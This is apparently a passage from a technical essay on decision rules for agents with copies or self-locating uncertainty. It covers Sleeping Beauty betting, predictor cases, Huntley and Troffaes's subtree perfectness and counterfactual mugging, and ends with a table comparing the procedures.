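An ignored waking lowers the probability that the causal halver assigns to the waking that counts. An ignored waking on tails makes the bet look better to the halver, and one on heads makes it look bad enough to refuse.

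For a causal thirder, an ignored waking adds nothing to the gains or losses but increases the total she divides by. With *k* ignored wakings on tails, she values the bet at 1/(*k* + 2), which shrinks as *k* grows but stays positive. The evidential thirder values it at (1 − 2*k*)/(*k* + 2), which falls towards −2.

A defender of evidential thirding can answer that the extra waking is irrelevant only to the experimenter. The agent might be having that experience now, and whether anyone uses her answer doesn't affect how probable that is. Anyone who gave heads a probability of 1/3 would refuse to risk 2 to win 3 on heads. The figure of −1/3 is also the average result of the bet when each waking is counted once. In 1,000 runs with about 500 heads, an agent that always accepts gains about 1,500 and loses about 1,000. But about 1,000 of its 1,500 wakings occur in runs where it loses 2, and only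 about 500 in runs where it gains 3, which gives an average of −1/3 per waking.

The defender then has to accept that refusing loses 0.5 per run on average. She could avoid this by counting only the wakings at which her answer matters, but the payoffs determine which those are, so her opinion about how the coin landed would depend on the payoffs. Cooper and colleagues' definition excludes such theories because it requires self-locating beliefs to be independent of the utilities.

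Her answer also relies on the story to specify how many times she wakes. Stories about predictors often don't specify the number of simulations. Cooper and colleagues note that a modeller who can reproduce a predictor with *N* simulations can also reproduce it with *N* + 1 by ignoring one. They prove that a causal thirder accepts the same policies in every such model.

An evidential thirder has no such guarantee. Suppose the predictor is right 75% of the time and the opaque box can hold $1,800. Taking one box then has an ex ante advantage of ½ × $1,800 − $1,000 = −$100. In the model where the predictor sometimes reverses a simulation's choice, an evidential thirder calculates the same advantage and takes both boxes. In the model with the coin, she assigns probability ⅔ to the case where the predictor copies a simulation. The advantage becomes ⅔ × $1,800 − $1,000 = +$200, so she takes one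 box. The predictor's accuracy is the same in both models, so a story that mentions only its accuracy does not determine her choice.

A world program can also contain idle copies, which are lines that call agent() and discard the result. These lines don't change the output as long as they finish running. But a proof about the output may have to establish that the calls finish, and the longer proof could exceed the search's limit.

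### Solving from the start and from the middle

Huntley and Troffaes call a rule subtree perfect if its solution to part of a tree doesn't depend on the larger tree around it. They adapted the idea from Reinhard Selten's subgame perfectness in game theory. In their opening example, someone can take scones or move on to a choice between cake and ice cream. If he plans to move on and take ice cream, he should also choose ice cream when the second choice is the whole problem.

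To run the test at a point in a tree, one solves the full tree and notes what the chosen policies prescribe from that point on. One then cuts out the part of the tree that begins there, updates the probabilities on the events that led to it, and solves it separately. The rule passes at that point if the two solutions match or if no chosen policy reaches it.

Maximising expected utility passes on ordinary trees in which every chance branch has a positive probability. Suppose an event *A* leads to a choice among options *X*, while its absence leads to a fixed gamble *Z*. The value of choosing *X* is

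P(*A*) × E[*X* | *A*] + P(not *A*) × E[*Z* | not *A*]

The second term is the same for every option, so the best *X* in the full tree is also the best after *A* has happened. If *A* has probability zero, every option ties in the full tree, even those that would be worse after *A*, so the test fails.

Some rules recommend a plan and later recommend departing from it. Suppose an agent judges each policy by its lowest expected value when the probability of *B* may be 0.2 or 0.8. A fair coin is tossed. On heads, the agent can accept or refuse a bet that wins 2 if *B* happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. On tails, it has no choice and gets a bet that wins 2 if *B* doesn't happen and loses 1 if it does. Before the toss, planning to accept on heads has an expected value of 0.5 whichever probability is correct, because the effects of *B*'s probability on the two bets cancel out. Planning to refuse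 has a lowest expected value of −0.2, so the agent plans to accept. After the coin lands heads, accepting has a lowest expected value of −0.4 and refusing is worth 0, so the agent refuses.

Huntley and Troffaes prove that a rule passes on every ordinary tree if it passes on all trees of two small types. In the first type, a chance event leads either to a choice or to a fixed gamble, as above. In the second, a first choice leads to one of two further choices.

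Their theorem assumes act-state independence, which means the agent's decisions don't influence the chance events. Counterfactual mugging violates this assumption if the modeller draws Omega's prediction as a chance event, because the agent's policy changes its probability. If the modeller instead draws the prediction as a choice point that shares an information set with the real request, the tree is still outside their framework, because the framework lets a policy prescribe a different act at each choice point.

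One can still run the test. Before the toss, paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing. In the part of the tree that begins with the real request, taken alone, paying costs $100, so refusing is better. The ex ante policy fails the test because the heads term, which contains the $10,000 that depends on the same policy, no longer cancels when one compares the two acts. Huntley and Troffaes describe subtree perfectness as excluding counterfactual reasoning, the kind that supports paying.

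Defenders of the ex ante rule can object that the cut separates the real request from the prediction, which is in the same information set, and game theorists don't normally let a subgame split an information set. If every cut has to leave information sets whole, the ex ante policy passes wherever it has a positive chance of reaching the subtree, because no choice inside the subtree then has to match a choice outside it. Whether the rule fails therefore depends on whether an agent that hears "tails" knows that it is facing the real request.

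If the modellers allow the cut, the format for the ex ante rule must also specify the starting point. Otherwise, two modellers could both apply the rule correctly and still get different answers.

A simpler test for rules that use self-locating beliefs is whether an agent that expects to follow the best plan would depart from it at a choice point. With exact copies, neither a causal thirder nor an evidential double halver who links her choices only within an information set would do so. An evidential double halver who also links her choices across information sets may depart from the plan, as Beauty did in the red and blue rooms. An evidential thirder can depart from it even with one information set. For example, she plans to accept the bet with the ignored waking on tails, then refuses it when she wakes. An agent that passes this test may still not follow the best plan, because it may expect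 to follow a worse policy that is also ratifiable.

How much such a conflict matters depends on whether the agent can reconsider. Huntley and Troffaes (2011) point out that only the agent's own resolve keeps it to a plan made in advance. They add that one could argue such a plan is acceptable only if the agent can't change its mind, for example because it has instructed other people to carry it out. Copies that run fixed instructions are close to that case, but the hitchhiker who has arrived in town can still reconsider.

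### Determinate rules that are wrong

A rule can pass the tests for ambiguity and still recommend bad policies. One example is the rule of following the policy with the *lowest* ex ante value, with a shared tie-break. It requires the same input as the usual rule and has a solution in every finite tree. Reordering the copies, renaming their actions or adding an idle copy doesn't change its recommendation. It is also subtree perfect whenever maximising is, because minimising a utility is the same as maximising its negative. In the green rooms, each copy following this rule accepts the deal about 95.5% of the time, for an average loss of about $21.09.

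Calling this rule wrong requires a standard from outside the tests, such as the agent's average payoff. People who agree that this rule is wrong may still judge the serious candidates by different standards. Someone who judges by average payoff, calculated before the coin toss, will count the evidential thirder's refusal as a mistake, while DiGiovanni would ask what the thirder should believe and do once she is awake. They can agree on whether a rule's instructions are complete without settling that dispute.

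The table applies the tests to the main procedures. Every row except the one for proof search assumes a finite tree with exact copies that can randomise. The table's evidential agents link their choices only within an information set.

| Procedure | What the modeller must supply | Does a solution exist? | Is it unique? | Same after reordering or renaming? | Same with idle copies? | Does the agent keep to the best plan? |
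| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summed credit | Deciders, and shares that add up to 1 | Yes | Apart from ties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highest ex ante value | Utilities, links and a starting point | Yes | Apart from ties | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a cut may split an information set |
| Causal, thirding | The same, and the number of copies | Yes | Often not | Yes | Yes | It can, but may also follow a worse policy |
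| Evidential, double halving | The same, and the number of copies | Yes | Apart from ties, with one information set | Yes | Yes | Yes with one information set; with several, it can, but may also follow a worse policy |
| Evidential, thirding | The same, and the number of copies | Yes for the driver | Yes for the driver | Yes | No | Not always |
| Causal, halving | The same, and the number of copies | Yes for the driver | Yes for the driver | Yes | No | Not always |
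| Proof search | Code, axioms, a length limit and a search order | Not always | Yes, once the code is fixed | May depend on the search order | Yes, if the length limit is high enough | Not if it can prove how a logical coin landed |
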